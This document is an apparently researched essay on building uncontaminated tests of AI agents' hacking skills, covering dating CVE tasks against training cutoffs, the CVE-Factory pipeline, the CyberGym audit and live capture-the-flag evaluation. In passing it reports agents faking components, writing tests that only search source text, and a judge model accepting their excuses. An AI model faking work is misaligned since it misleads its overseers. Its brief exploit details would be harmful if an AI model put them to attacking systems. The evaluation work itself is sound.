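*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the disclosure date for 1,507 bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds many random inputs to open-source programs until they crash. These bugs were disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. Many such bugs never get a CVE number, so CVE publication dates would not have covered the whole set.

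The fix date would have been a better choice, and it is unusually easy to find for OSS-Fuzz bugs. The service updates its copy of each project daily and keeps rerunning the input that caused the crash. When the crash stops, the fix must be among the previous day's changes, and Wang and colleagues tested those changes to find it. They then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the fix's message as the task description, and they dropped bugs whose messages were too vague. Every CyberGym task therefore comes from a fix whose public message gave useful information about the flaw. If the flaw was disclosed after the fix, that information was public before the task's official date.

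### Flaws from just before the cutoff

Models tend to know little about flaws from just before their cutoff, because much of the writing about a flaw comes later. Some of that delay is deliberate. Mozilla explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that it ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix and publishing an advisory. The fullest account of a Firefox flaw can therefore be one of the last to appear.

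Other projects also keep discussing a flaw long after its announcement. *A Quantitative Study of Security Bug Fixes of GitHub Repositories* (2020) gives the example of CVE-2014-3618, which someone reported to NixOS, a Linux distribution, about a year after the NVD published it. About half of the security bug reports the study sampled only discussed the problem and contained no fix.

Exploit code that appears quickly partly offsets this thin coverage. If a working exploit is public within a week of the CVE entry, a model trained a month later could have seen it. But many flaws never get a public exploit, and a model is more likely to miss a single copy of one than dozens of copies and explanations. Coverage of a typical flaw probably stays thin for a few months, though nobody seems to have measured this for vulnerabilities.

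In the "before" group, these barely covered tasks shrink the measured difference, just as tasks from between the cutoff and the release do.

### A procedure for dating tasks

The two groups need different dates because they have to support different claims. A task in the "after" group should have had nothing useful in public before the line. A task in the "before" group should have had plenty in public, for long enough that it probably reached the training data. A tester can sort the tasks as follows:

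1. For each task, find the fix, the first release that contained it, the earliest advisory from anyone, the CVE entry, and any write-up or exploit code. Follow the links in the CVE entry to the code change, then look for a public bug report or mailing-list discussion that came before it.
2. Take the earliest of these as the task's earliest public date, even if the fix had an uninformative message. Record which document it came from, so that others can check it.
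3. Treat dates stored with the code with some care. Git, the system that most projects use, records when a developer wrote a change and when someone last applied it, but not when it reached the public server. A fix prepared in private can therefore look older than it is. That is safe for the "after" group, and it costs at most some usable tasks.
4. Put a task in the "after" group only if its earliest public date falls after the model's release. If too few tasks qualify and the line has to be the training cutoff plus a month, add a further 30 days to allow for public discussion that the search missed. The 30 days are a judgement.
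5. If the fix for an open-source flaw cannot be found, leave the task out of the "after" group. No reasonable margin would cover the lags of more than a year described above. For closed-source software, use the day on which the maker published the repaired files or the advisory, unless someone else disclosed the flaw earlier.
6. Put a task in the "before" group only if its CVE entry (or equivalent advisory) appeared at least six months before the earliest cutoff that the developer states. If there is a public write-up or exploit, that should be six months old at the cutoff too. The six months are also a judgement, based on the delays at Mozilla and KernelCTF.
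7. Leave out everything else. This includes any task, like the Astropy flaw, whose fix is too early for one group and whose CVE entry is too late for the other.

Claude Fable 5's developer gives its cutoff only as January 2026, and six months before the start of that month is 1 July 2025. The "before" group would contain flaws whose CVE entries and write-ups were public by 30 June 2025. The "after" group would contain flaws with nothing public until 10 June 2026 or later. The excluded period between them lasts a little over eleven months.

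Most of the discarded tasks are older ones, which testers have to spare. CyberGym has 1,365 tasks older than GPT-4.1's cutoff and 142 newer ones, so losing six months of older tasks would hardly affect the precision of a comparison. Losing newer tasks would reduce it more, which is why step 4 allows an earlier start for the "after" group.

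## Building a test from newly disclosed vulnerabilities

A CVE entry is usually a short description with a few links. To make a hacking task from it, a tester needs a running copy of the flawed software and a program that can tell whether an attack worked. The work has seven steps:

1. Collect new CVE entries and find each flaw's earliest public date.
2. Keep the flaws whose software the tester can obtain and run.
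3. Rebuild the vulnerable version, with everything it depends on.
4. Write an automatic check for a successful attack, and an attack that passes it.
5. Run the same attack on the fixed version, where the check should fail.
6. Remove the fix and other unintended hints from what the agent can see.
7. Cut off the agent's internet access, because the answers are now online.

Experts have mostly done this by hand. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that automates much of the work and was used to build the LiveCVEBench test. The paper also reports how often the system failed and why, which shows testers what to expect at each step.

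### Choosing the vulnerabilities

The CVE list gained 7,152 entries in December 2025 alone, but many of them concern software or hardware that a tester can't get, or give too little detail to work from. Few entries link directly to a fix. *PoCEvolve* (2026), a study of building exploits from patches, found links to GitHub fixes in 31,935 of 359,627 entries, or about 9%, and retrieved fixes for 26,803 of them. In 97.1% of those cases, developers had written the fix before the CVE entry appeared, by a median of 18 days, so the date check will rule out some candidates.

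GitHub's database of security advisories is another common source. Its reviewed entries usually name the affected package and versions, which makes the flawed software easier to install. But GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* describes a review system handling more volume than it was designed for, so reviewed entries may be delayed.

Luo and colleagues started from CVEs published between May and December 2025. They scored each entry by how easy it looked to reproduce:

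| Feature of the entry | Points |
|---|---|
| Link to a proof of concept or exploit | +30 |
| Confirmation of an exploit in data from the US agency CISA | +20 to +25 |
| Link to a fix | +15 |
| Details of the attack in the description | +5 |
| Software in Python or Node.js | +20 |
| Software in PHP, including WordPress plugins | +15 to +18 |
| Software in Java, Go or Rust | +5 to +12 |
| Software in C or C++ | +2 to +5 |
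| Operating systems | −30 |
| Firmware and connected devices | −50 |

They then sampled CVEs from each month, favouring the 25 weaknesses that MITRE ranks as most dangerous but allowing at most ten CVEs of any one type or from any one project. Finally, a language model removed near-duplicates and anything that would not run in a Linux container (a lightweight, isolated copy of a system), leaving 554 candidates.

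### What the selection leaves out

Under these rules, a WordPress plugin flaw with a public exploit and a linked fix scores at least 60 points, while a C library flaw with only a linked fix scores at most 20. This scoring is a sensible way to find tasks that will work, but it affects what the test measures.

Preferring vulnerabilities with public proofs of concept favours flaws that someone has already triggered, which are probably easier than average. It also makes the newest flaws less likely to be included, because researchers have had less time to publish anything about them. A model's score on such a set therefore probably overstates how well it would do on new vulnerabilities in general.

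The skew toward web software is just as strong. Luo and colleagues class 119 of LiveCVEBench's 190 tasks as web-related, and PHP appears in 76. A good score on these tasks is little evidence that a model can attack phones, routers or operating system kernels.

Test builders also exclude software that doesn't fit in a container and flaws that need a second program to do any harm. In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) collected 1,738 flaws in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, and excluded 122 of them. In 74 of those, the package produces something unsafe, but the damage happens only when another program uses it. For example, the package shell-quote can return a string containing an attacker's command but never runs that string itself.

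Building the tasks narrows the selection further, because some are harder to build than others. In Luo and colleagues' run, 65.3% of attempts on JavaScript software produced a usable task, compared with 46.1% for shell scripts. Attempts to build tasks with two containers succeeded slightly more often than those with one, because most two-container tasks pair a web application with a database, which agents handle well.

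Recent flaws also cluster in a few projects. The five packages with the most advisories accounted for 7% of Afonso and colleagues' advisories from 2021 and 32% of those from 2026. OpenClaw, an AI agent program, had 56 of the 278 advisories from 2026. That year, 125 advisories concerned a type of weakness that developers had already patched in the same package. The new flaw may be a different bug, but a model may have read about the earlier one, so a tester should limit the number of tasks per project and compare each new flaw with that project's older advisories.

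None of this prevents a fair comparison between models on the same tasks. But a tester can fairly compare old tasks with new ones only if both were selected by the same rules.

### Rebuilding the vulnerable software

CVE-Factory builds a task in six stages, each with its own AI agent. A central program runs scripts to determine when to move to the next stage, so an agent can't move the task forward just by declaring its work finished.

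1. *Information collection.* An agent reads the CVE entry, follows its links and searches the web. It writes a summary for the other agents, or stops if the software is proprietary or its source has disappeared.
2. *File generation.* A second agent writes the instructions for the task, a reference fix and two sets of tests. One set checks whether the flaw is present and the other checks whether the software still works.
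3. *Environment construction.* A third agent builds the containers without seeing the tests or the fix, so that it cannot fake the results they expect.
4. *Vulnerability verification.* The program runs both sets of tests on the unfixed software. The flaw should show up and everything else should work. If not, another agent has up to three attempts to repair the environment.
5. *Solution verification.* The program applies the reference fix and runs the tests again. Now both sets should pass.
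6. *Final validation.* The last agent checks the whole task from beginning to end and looks for fake components, superficial tests and leaked answers.

Dividing the work into stages seems to matter. On a sample of 31 CVEs, a single coding agent completed none, CVE-Factory completed 90.3%, and a version of CVE-Factory with the last three stages merged completed 58.1%.

Luo and colleagues compared CVE-Factory's work with 215 repair tasks that experts had built for an earlier test, PatchEval. CVE-Factory's fixes passed the experts' tests 95% of the time. The experts' fixes worked in CVE-Factory's environments 96% of the time, excluding cases where CVE-Factory's tests were stricter. The system took an average of 48 minutes per task, while experts report taking 5 to 24 hours.

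### How many candidates became usable tasks

The newer CVEs were a harder trial because nobody had built these tasks before. Luo and colleagues report 454 candidates in their introduction and 554 in their account of the experiment. The second number must be right, since it is the sum of the 499 successes and 55 failures they report.

They then checked the 499 reported successes by hand and rejected 187, leaving 312 usable tasks, or 56.3% of the candidates. Their headline figure of 66.2% excludes cases they consider impossible to reproduce. It matches 312 out of 471, the number of candidates left after subtracting 42 with inaccessible software, 35 that failed because of CVE-Factory's own scripts for reading test results, and 6 with outside problems such as network timeouts. Someone planning a new test should use the 56.3% figure, because failures in the tester's own scripts also reduce the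 number of usable tasks.

Even so, automation saves a great deal of time. If every attempt takes 48 minutes, producing 312 usable tasks from 554 attempts takes about 85 minutes per task. Manual checking adds to that time, and a tester can't skip it because more than a third of the reported successes were bad.

The rejected tasks had these faults:

- In 94, the agents had built an imitation of the software instead of installing the real thing. For 42 of these the real software was unavailable.
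- In 51, the tests searched the source code for certain text and never ran an attack.
- In 24, the environment gave away the fix.
- The other 18 had invalid fixes or tests, or bypassed the part of the software that a user would go through.

Many of the imitations and superficial tests stem from an early decision. In one case, the first agent noted that the program was too complex and chose to imitate it, and the later agents accepted this. Luo and colleagues tried replacing manual checking with an AI judge, which at first accepted the same excuses and wrongly approved 16 of 70 cases. After they told it to ignore the other agents' explanations and look for ten listed faults, it agreed with human reviewers on 500 CVEs. A tester could have such a judge do most of the checking and still inspect a sample by hand.

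### Turning a repair task into an attack

LiveCVEBench tests whether agents can repair software, so its tasks would need changes to serve as a hacking test. One task uses CVE-2025-10686, a flaw in a WordPress plugin that displays customer testimonials. The plugin lets a logged-in editor choose a page layout by name, but an editor who enters a file path instead can make the server run other files. The agent reads a complaint written as if by a user, then edits the plugin's code. It passes if the plugin still works and the attack fails.

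A repair agent has to be able to change the software, but an attacking agent must not control the target, because it could then produce the required effect without exploiting anything. In the WordPress example, the tester could run the site in one container and the agent in another, give the agent an editor's login, and hide a random secret in a file on the server. The agent would succeed by submitting the secret.

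The tester can still use CVE-Factory's other files. Its vulnerability test contains an attack, which the tester can adapt to prove that the task is solvable. Its reference fix provides the second version of the software, where the attack should fail. The tester has to rewrite the user's complaint, though, because it names the faulty file and function.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes an earlier system that was built for attacks from the start. For each flaw, its agents write a checking program that sets up the target, runs the exploit and releases a flag if the exploit worked. The system completed 48.4% of the 31 CVEs above.

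### Checking that an attack is real

The success check should require something the agent can't know in advance. Jang and colleagues have agents read eight bytes from a memory address that changes with every run, so copying a published exploit is not enough. For Firefox, Xiao and colleagues require the agent to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript shouldn't be able to reach. For Windows, they recompile the agent's code on a fresh machine and check whether an ordinary user has gained full control.

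Afonso and colleagues go furthest in defining a valid attack. Their rules for Node.js packages are:

1. Data from the attacker has to enter through the package's public functions and reach the dangerous operation.
2. The attack has to produce a visible effect, such as a new file.
3. The attack code may not use any ability that would produce this effect without the flaw. If the flaw lets an attacker run commands, for example, the attack code may not run commands itself.
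4. The check has to fail before the attack, which rules out checks that always pass.

They inspected 100 of the attacks that passed these rules and found all of them valid. The drawback is that only 1,159 of the 1,616 flaws in the collection (72%) have an attack that passed everything, and the rest await manual inspection.

The next step is to run the attack against the fixed version, because a tester can't assume that an official fix works. Afonso and colleagues had a supposed fix for 947 of their flaws. It stopped the attack in 812 cases and failed in 94, while the other 41 fixes would not install or were no longer available. Some of the 94 failures may come from advisories that name the wrong version.

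Checks on both repairs and attacks can go wrong. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* describes a test with 20 CVEs in which five security tests rejected valid fixes. Correcting those tests raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 points. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks are easier to judge than repairs, because a captured flag, a crash or a working exploit is its own proof. However, CVE-Bench's success checks for attacks have also been corrected since its first version, as *CyberEvolver* (2026) recounts, and a crash proves that the software has a flaw without showing which one.

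### The CyberGym audit

CyberGym is a test built from OSS-Fuzz bugs. Agents get a description of a flaw and the vulnerable source code, and have to write an input that crashes the program. The input counts as a success if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked all 1,507 tasks. They took the original crash report as the definition of the intended flaw, and compared it with the description, the fix and both versions of the program. In 338 tasks (22.4%) something didn't match:

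| Problem | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The fixed version still contains part of the intended flaw | 178 |
| The description also fits a second flaw, which the fixed version still has | 27 |
| The description and the fix both concern a different flaw | 110 |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 |
| Only the fix is unrelated | 9 |

The first two problems can cause a correct answer to be graded as a failure. In a task from rawspeed, a library for reading camera files, the developers had added a missing check to one branch of a function but overlooked another branch with the same flaw. The model GLM-5.3 produced an input that crashed the vulnerable version in the right place. The input also crashed the fixed version, apparently through the overlooked branch, so the model earned no credit.

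The test can also wrongly pass a model that didn't trigger the intended flaw. In a task from HarfBuzz, a text layout library, GLM-5.3 triggered a completely different flaw and passed because the developers had fixed that one too by the later version.

In GLM-5.3's full run, 1,286 inputs passed CyberGym's check, a success rate of 85.3%. Ding and Wu judged that 89 of these hit a different flaw from the intended one, and they had too little evidence to decide on 10 more. If these 99 are not counted as successes, the rate drops to 78.8%. Of the 1,052 passes on tasks whose materials looked fine, 39 hit the wrong flaw, so the attacks themselves need checking even when the tasks are carefully prepared.

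These numbers are estimates. The same language model labelled every task twice, and experts decided the 107 cases where its two answers differed. Reviewers rechecked 90 of the other 1,400 tasks without seeing the model's labels and overturned two of them. No one has independently checked the verdicts on which flaw GLM-5.3 hit, and those verdicts cover only one run of one model.

A tester who uses vulnerabilities from the last few weeks is more likely to run into the most common problem, an incomplete fix. The rawspeed developers later noticed the branch they had overlooked and fixed it, but someone who builds a task right after the first fix has no later correction to compare it with. They may not discover the gap until a valid attack fails the check. Ding and Wu don't blame haste for the errors, though, and CyberGym includes vulnerabilities from as far back as 2017.

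The tester can make the fixed version by applying only the security fix to the vulnerable code, rather than using the next release, which may also repair other flaws. The tester can also try variations of the reference attack on the fixed version. Someone should also read a sample of the successful attacks to see which flaw they used. For their Windows tasks, Xiao and colleagues have a language model do this by rerunning each exploit and confirming that the exploit depends on the assigned flaw.

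### Removing hints

Testers decide what to give the agent based on the skill they want to measure. Xiao and colleagues were studying attackers who start from a published patch, so they gave the agent the patch. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find a flaw, so it names one to seven files to search and withholds the CVE's number, description and fix. Scores from such different set-ups are not comparable, even when the flaws are equally new.

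Unintended hints are more of a problem. A copy of a project's code repository often includes its history, which may contain the fix. *SIExBench*, a test of repairing leaks of sensitive information, deletes all later changes, while *VEX-Bench* (2026) gives agents a single snapshot of the code with no history. Changelogs, test files and leftover copies of the repaired package can also reveal the answer, as happened in 24 of CVE-Factory's rejected tasks.

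### Closing the network

Blocking the container's own connection doesn't always stop an agent from looking up the answer, because some companies let their models search the web from the company's servers. *SIExBench* (2026) blocked everything except requests to the model, but one model still had such a search tool switched on. It solved 64 of the 161 tasks with the tool and 58 without it, though some of that difference could be chance. The researchers read the records of every run to make sure no other model had used one. A tester should switch off the company's search tool and check the logs for signs of searching.

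An agent with no internet also can't download the packages that the target needs, so the tester has to provide them beforehand. Afonso and colleagues keep their own copy of every package version they use. This also keeps the tasks usable if a version is removed from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. For 37 of the flaws they collected, the vulnerable version was already gone. Their store also contains the fixed versions, which a tester who borrows the idea has to keep away from the agent, because it could find the flaw by comparing the fixed and vulnerable versions.

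### Waiting for patches

A published hacking task can help real attackers, since many people install updates late. Luo and colleagues used only flaws with an official patch, made the most dangerous proofs of concept harmless, and restricted the data to research use. Afonso and colleagues found that the latest versions of two popular packages were still vulnerable, although the advisories listed them as safe. They reported this privately and are withholding the names and the exploits until the advisories are corrected. Xiao and colleagues limited their Firefox tests to flaws whose fixes had been public for at least 90 days.

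Waiting to publish a task uses up much of the time in which it is new. If a flaw first became public on 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a tester who waited 90 days could publish the task on 8 September. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September with a training cutoff of June 2026, so that model's training data might already include the flaw when the task came out.

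The wait matters less if the tester runs the test before publishing it. The tester can build the task and run it in an isolated environment soon after the patch without revealing anything to attackers, report the scores then, and release the exploits months later. But outsiders can't check the tasks in the meantime.

### Recent test sets and how they stay new

Several groups have published sets of recent or previously unseen flaws in 2026, and they renew them in different ways, or not at all.

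| Test set | What the agent or tool does | Where the flaws come from | Size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCVEBench, by Luo and colleagues | Repairs a flaw | CVE list, May to December 2025 | 190 | Promised, with no fixed schedule |
| x.js, by Afonso and colleagues | Finds, exploits or repairs a flaw | Mostly GitHub advisories up to mid-2026 | 1,616, of which 1,159 have fully validated exploits | Automated process for new advisories |
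| Windows tasks, by Xiao and colleagues | Exploits a flaw, starting from the patch | Microsoft patches, January and February 2026 | 21 | None, a single study |
| HoF-Bench, by Simecek and colleagues | Finds a flaw in given files | CVEs that the security company AISLE found with AI | 95 | None, a fixed set |
| CWE-bench, by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Finds and repairs flaws | Flaws that the researchers inserted themselves | 250 | 150 tasks stay private |

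N-Day-Bench, from Winfunc Research, also follows the post-cutoff rule and tests whether models can find vulnerabilities disclosed after their knowledge cutoff.

LiveCVEBench is the clearest example of a test set that needs updates to stay newer than models' training data. All its original tasks come from 2025, so none postdates Claude Fable 5's January 2026 cutoff. The project promises regular additions on its website, HIT-SCIR-LACG × Kuaishou Technology's *LiveCVEBench*, but in March 2026 the timeline there still ended on 31 December 2025. The leaderboard also includes some tasks converted from PatchEval, which contains much older flaws, so a model's overall score does not measure performance on post-cutoff vulnerabilities alone.

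The x.js collection includes flaws from later in 2026 and has an automated way to add more, but it covers only four types of weakness in one kind of software. It provides working exploits for its flaws, but a tester would still have to write the agent's instructions and remove the answers.

The Windows tasks come closest to the complete hacking test this procedure describes. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, crashed the system through 18 of the 21 flaws and gained full control through 8. Xiao and colleagues describe all the flaws as newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs, but this is uncertain for two of the weaker models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic gives their cutoff as January 2026, and Microsoft published some of the patches that month. For those two models, a stricter test would count only the flaws patched in February.

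An AI system discovered every flaw in HoF-Bench, so the set leaves out any that such systems tend to miss. Simecek and colleagues also kept only projects where they could place at least five of these flaws in a single version of the code. This makes the test cheap to run but limits the set to eight projects.

CWE-bench avoids the wait for new CVEs. Its makers insert new flaws into real projects and keep most of the tasks private, so there is no published fix for a model to have read. The inserted flaws also put no real users at risk. But they are less realistic than CVEs, because the researchers decide what the flaws look like and where they go, whereas a CVE records a mistake that developers made and overlooked.

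## Testing on security competitions that are new or still running

Testing on capture-the-flag competitions takes much less work than testing on new vulnerabilities, because the organisers build the challenges, host them and check the flags. The challenges are also easier to date, because the public normally first sees them when the event starts. But the tester has to accept the organisers' timetable and rules.

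### When to run the agent

An agent can attempt the challenges during the competition, in the days after it ends, or months later from a saved copy.

| Timing | Freshness | Repeatability | Comparison with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the event | Best, because write-ups don't exist yet | Poor, since most events last a day or two | Same challenges and same hours |
| Just after it | New to the model, but write-ups are appearing online | Good while the servers stay up | Final scoreboard, without the same deadline |
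| Later, from an archive | Depends on the model's training cutoff | Best, if the copy works | Saved scores or solve counts only |

Of these options, only testing a model during the event works without a known training cutoff, so it suits models whose developers give no cutoff date or change a model without renaming it. The agent can also keep its internet access, since there is normally no solution online yet. Lee and colleagues consider this access important because human players search the web too, and an agent without search may perform below its full ability.

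Teams often write up their solutions soon after a competition ends. The top 25 teams in the preliminary round of Codegate 2026, a Korean competition, had to send write-ups to the organisers within 24 hours of the end, according to the rules listed on the competition-tracking site CTFtime. Players often publish their write-ups too, so a tester who starts after the event should restrict the agent's network access. A late test can still be informative. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) report that an agent they ran after a university event for beginners solved 20 challenges in under ten minutes, although the organisers had told them that language models were not much help.

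Testers can rerun archived challenges whenever they like, but the challenges eventually become too old for testing newer models. The training site pwn.college keeps a copy of that Codegate round, *Codegate CTF 2026 Preliminary*, and lists the number of solves for each challenge. The round took place on 28 March 2026, so its challenges count as new to Claude Fable 5 only under the looser rule, which counts from the model's training cutoff instead of its release. They are too old for Fable 5.1.

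The best plan is usually to run the agent during the event, save everything, and repeat the runs offline later.

### How CTFusion enters several agents as one team

Comparing several agents at a live event creates a problem. If each agent has its own account, the extra teams distort the ranking. If they share an account, the first agent to solve a challenge closes it for the others. CTFusion, the system that Lee and colleagues built, solves this with a relay between the agents and the competition:

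1. The tester registers one team. A control panel assigns challenges to the agents and gives them comparable computing resources.
2. Each agent gets the challenge descriptions and files through a shared server, which typically downloads each file only once.
3. The agents work in separate containers and submit their flags to the relay.
4. If no agent has solved the challenge yet, the relay sends a correct flag on to the competition, and the team scores.
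5. If another agent has already solved it, the relay checks the new flag itself and sends nothing to the competition.
6. Only the agent that submitted the flag learns the result. The others still see the challenge as unsolved.

The relay cannot recognise a correct flag until the first solve, so wrong guesses before then presumably reach the competition's server. The team's official score also combines all the agents' solves, so the tester has to work out separately where each agent would have placed.

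CTFusion connects to events that use CTFd, a common program for running competitions. Lee and colleagues found that 45 of the 192 online events they checked used CTFd, and they could not determine the software for another 73.

### What the live test found

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. The researchers entered five live events in July and August 2025, after all the models' training cutoffs: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF. Each pairing of a model and an agent program had up to three attempts at a challenge, with a limit of about $3 per attempt, and one correct flag counted as success. For comparison, the researchers ran the same pairings on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench that predate the cutoffs.

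The published percentages fit a total of 176 live challenges, which gives these counts:

| Model | Agent program | Live events, of 176 | NYU CTF Bench, of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 17 (9.7%) | 35 (19.4%) |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 9 (5.1%) | 26 (14.4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 12 (6.8%) | 31 (17.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 10 (5.7%) | 23 (12.8%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 9 (5.1%) | 22 (12.2%) |
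| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 9 (5.1%) | 19 (10.6%) |

The paper's headline figures, 6.3% on live events and 14.4% on the older set, are plain averages over these six pairings. GPT-4.1 with D-CIPHER also scores 14.4% on the older set, but this is a coincidence. The text gives GPT-4.1 a live average of 7.1%, which looks wrong because its two pairings average 7.4%.

Every pairing of model and agent program did more than twice as well on the older challenges as on the live events. Lee and colleagues report that the models ranked in the same order on both, with GPT-4.1 first, Gemini second and Claude third. That order holds when results are averaged over the two agent programs, but the gaps on live events are small, with 26, 22 and 18 solves. With D-CIPHER alone, Gemini came first by one challenge and the other two tied. This evidence is too weak to show that old challenges rank models correctly.

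The agents were also poor competitors. At SekaiCTF, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA would have placed 651st among 2,239 teams, and the other five pairings solved no challenges. The best placing would have been 90th of 1,059, by Claude with D-CIPHER at CubeCTF.

### Difficulty or memory

Lee and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty. The live challenges may simply have been harder.

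They tried to isolate the effect of memory by telling D-CIPHER not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the challenge, then rerunning GPT-4.1 and Gemini on the older set. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. But an instruction can't remove what a model has learned, and this one may also have discouraged the model from using ordinary security knowledge. Giving the same instruction on the live challenges would have been a useful control, because memory of the solutions could not explain a drop there.

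*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) wrongly summarises the study as finding 71 "memorization events" and a 29% drop in success after their removal. The 71 cases were attempts to look up solutions online in a separate experiment, and the 29% drop followed the change of instruction.

Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using the weights that CTFtime gives events in its team rankings. The five live events have an average weight of 39.6 and the older ones 31.6, which they take as a sign that difficulty was broadly comparable. But these weights are a poor measure of difficulty. CTFtime says that a weight depends on the tasks and the level of organisation, and on the participating teams or a public vote. According to its page *WTF is CTF?*, new events and those with a weight below 25 can get at most 25, and most others at most one and a half times the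 previous year's weight. The security company OtterSec tells organisers that the longer an event has been running, the higher the weight it can reach.

Three of the five live events, which supplied about 60% of the live challenges, have weights between 24.4 and 24.8, just under that limit. Voters evidently gave them nearly the highest weight available, which is weak evidence of how hard they were.

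The voters' comments show that they also judge events on things other than difficulty. On one event's CTFtime page, a voter gave the maximum of 25 points while calling the challenges "still easy a bit". In May 2026, a voter on another CTFtime page gave 1 point and complained of delays, weak infrastructure, reused challenges and the lack of an AI rule. The weights of older events are erratic too. In NYU CTF Bench, the 2020 qualifying round has a weight of 59.0 and the 2021 round 20.5. The challenges are unlikely to have become that much easier in a year, and CTFtime changed its voting rules in 2021.

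So we can't tell from the weights whether there is a difference in difficulty. Contamination could plausibly have contributed to the twofold gap, but this comparison can't show how much.

### How newer agents have done

All three models are now well out of date. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran D-CIPHER with six 2026 models and the same $3 limit. The models recovered 1,056 flags in 1,435 attempts, or 74%. These scores are not directly comparable with those above because the study used other sets of older challenges, some of them much easier. Depending on the set, only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags came with evidence of a real exploit, which is a reason to keep full logs at live events too. The newest models are stronger still. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the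 model, with its safeguards off, solved the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range in all 12 runs, though a range is a mock network for practising attacks and not a competition.

Recent results from competitions are far better than those of 2025, though they vary a lot with the field.

*STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an agent that won a four-hour event at Florida State University in November 2025. The agent scored 215 points, and the best human team scored 205. Twenty-two teams solved at least one challenge. The agent's developers regard the result as proof that an agent can win such an event, but not as evidence that theirs is generally better than human experts.

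Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran 12 combinations of agent program and Claude model alongside a 24-hour university event. The 17 challenges were all new. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32. That is less than $6 per challenge, so a larger budget is unlikely to explain the improvement over the CTFusion study, which allowed up to $9. But this score was the best of 12, and a tester who had to choose one combination in advance could have done worse.

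*24 Hours, 40 Challenges*, claw-stack's own blog post, reports that its agents worked unattended through BearcatCTF 2026, solved 40 of 44 challenges and came 20th of 362 teams. That so high a score earned only 20th place shows that some events now leave little room to distinguish between the strongest teams.

The Codegate 2026 finals in July were much harder. The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) describes a special guest entry, an agent from the organisers and the Korean university KAIST. It came 18th in the general division, according to the Korean-language article by 유 (2026), *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*. Only 20 teams had places in that final, 19 from the preliminary round plus the previous year's winner, according to CTFtime. An agent could place low in this field and still place high at a university event. Its opponents also had help from AI, since 유 reports that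 strategies combining several AI models decided who won.

### Organisers' permission and AI rules

A tester should ask the organisers before entering an agent. A rule that lets players use AI is not necessarily permission to enter an agent that works alone, and the rules vary widely:

- *Full bans.* LakeCTF, run at the Swiss university EPFL, forbids generative AI of any kind, including code completion. Its explanation in *The no-LLM policy* is that language models are "too good at solving CTF challenges". EPFL reports that players reacted very positively.
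- *Partial limits.* The 2026 DEF CON qualifiers allowed AI but not for solving a challenge outright, according to Macaulay and colleagues.
- *Separate divisions.* UMassCTF (2026) offered the same challenges in a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one for players who prefer the traditional, human-centred competition.
- *Contests that welcome AI.* AI Village's *HalCTF* was an event for autonomous agents at DEF CON 34. Agents had to send their requests to a central model service, so a tester would need to check that it offered the right model. OWASP's *The Fine Print*, the rules of another contest, encourages AI tools, but that contest scores patches instead of flags.

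Breaking a competition's rules can end the test early. RITSEC, an online event that banned fully AI-solved challenges, removed about a hundred teams after it closed. According to Macaulay and colleagues, the organisers looked for invented flags, required write-ups from teams eligible for prizes and interviewed the top teams about the hardest challenges. Another event, Silly CTF, set a trap by including a flag with a warning that anyone who submitted it would be banned. Human players would stop, but an agent looking for anything in the right format might submit it. If the agents share an account, as in CTFusion, one such mistake could get them all banned.

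Even with permission, an agent can spoil the event for other players by taking a place on the scoreboard. Tang and colleagues avoided this by giving the agents a separate scoreboard. Organisers who agree to a separate scoreboard can also provide the challenge files and flags after the event.

### Challenges that disappear and runs that can't be repeated

Many challenges need a live server, which organisers often switch off after the event. Lee and colleagues couldn't identify the software used by 73 competitions, all of which had closed their servers or restricted access to them. Older collections also have missing parts. Of the 210 challenges in NYU CTF Bench, 26 had problems such as missing files or links to unavailable addresses, and five couldn't be repaired because essential files were gone.

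Models also become unavailable. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their later experiment because Anthropic had retired the original version.

The short duration of an event also limits the number of runs. SekaiCTF and scriptCTF took place on the same weekend, with about 37 challenges each. Six pairings with three attempts at each challenge could need 1,332 attempts in 48 hours. There was no time for the repeated runs needed for reliable error bars, and Lee and colleagues describe their scores as point estimates. The metric combines the three attempts at each challenge into one result, so they provide only one measurement of the score. Challenges from the same event also share authors and style, so 176 challenges from five events provide less evidence than 176 independent challenges would.

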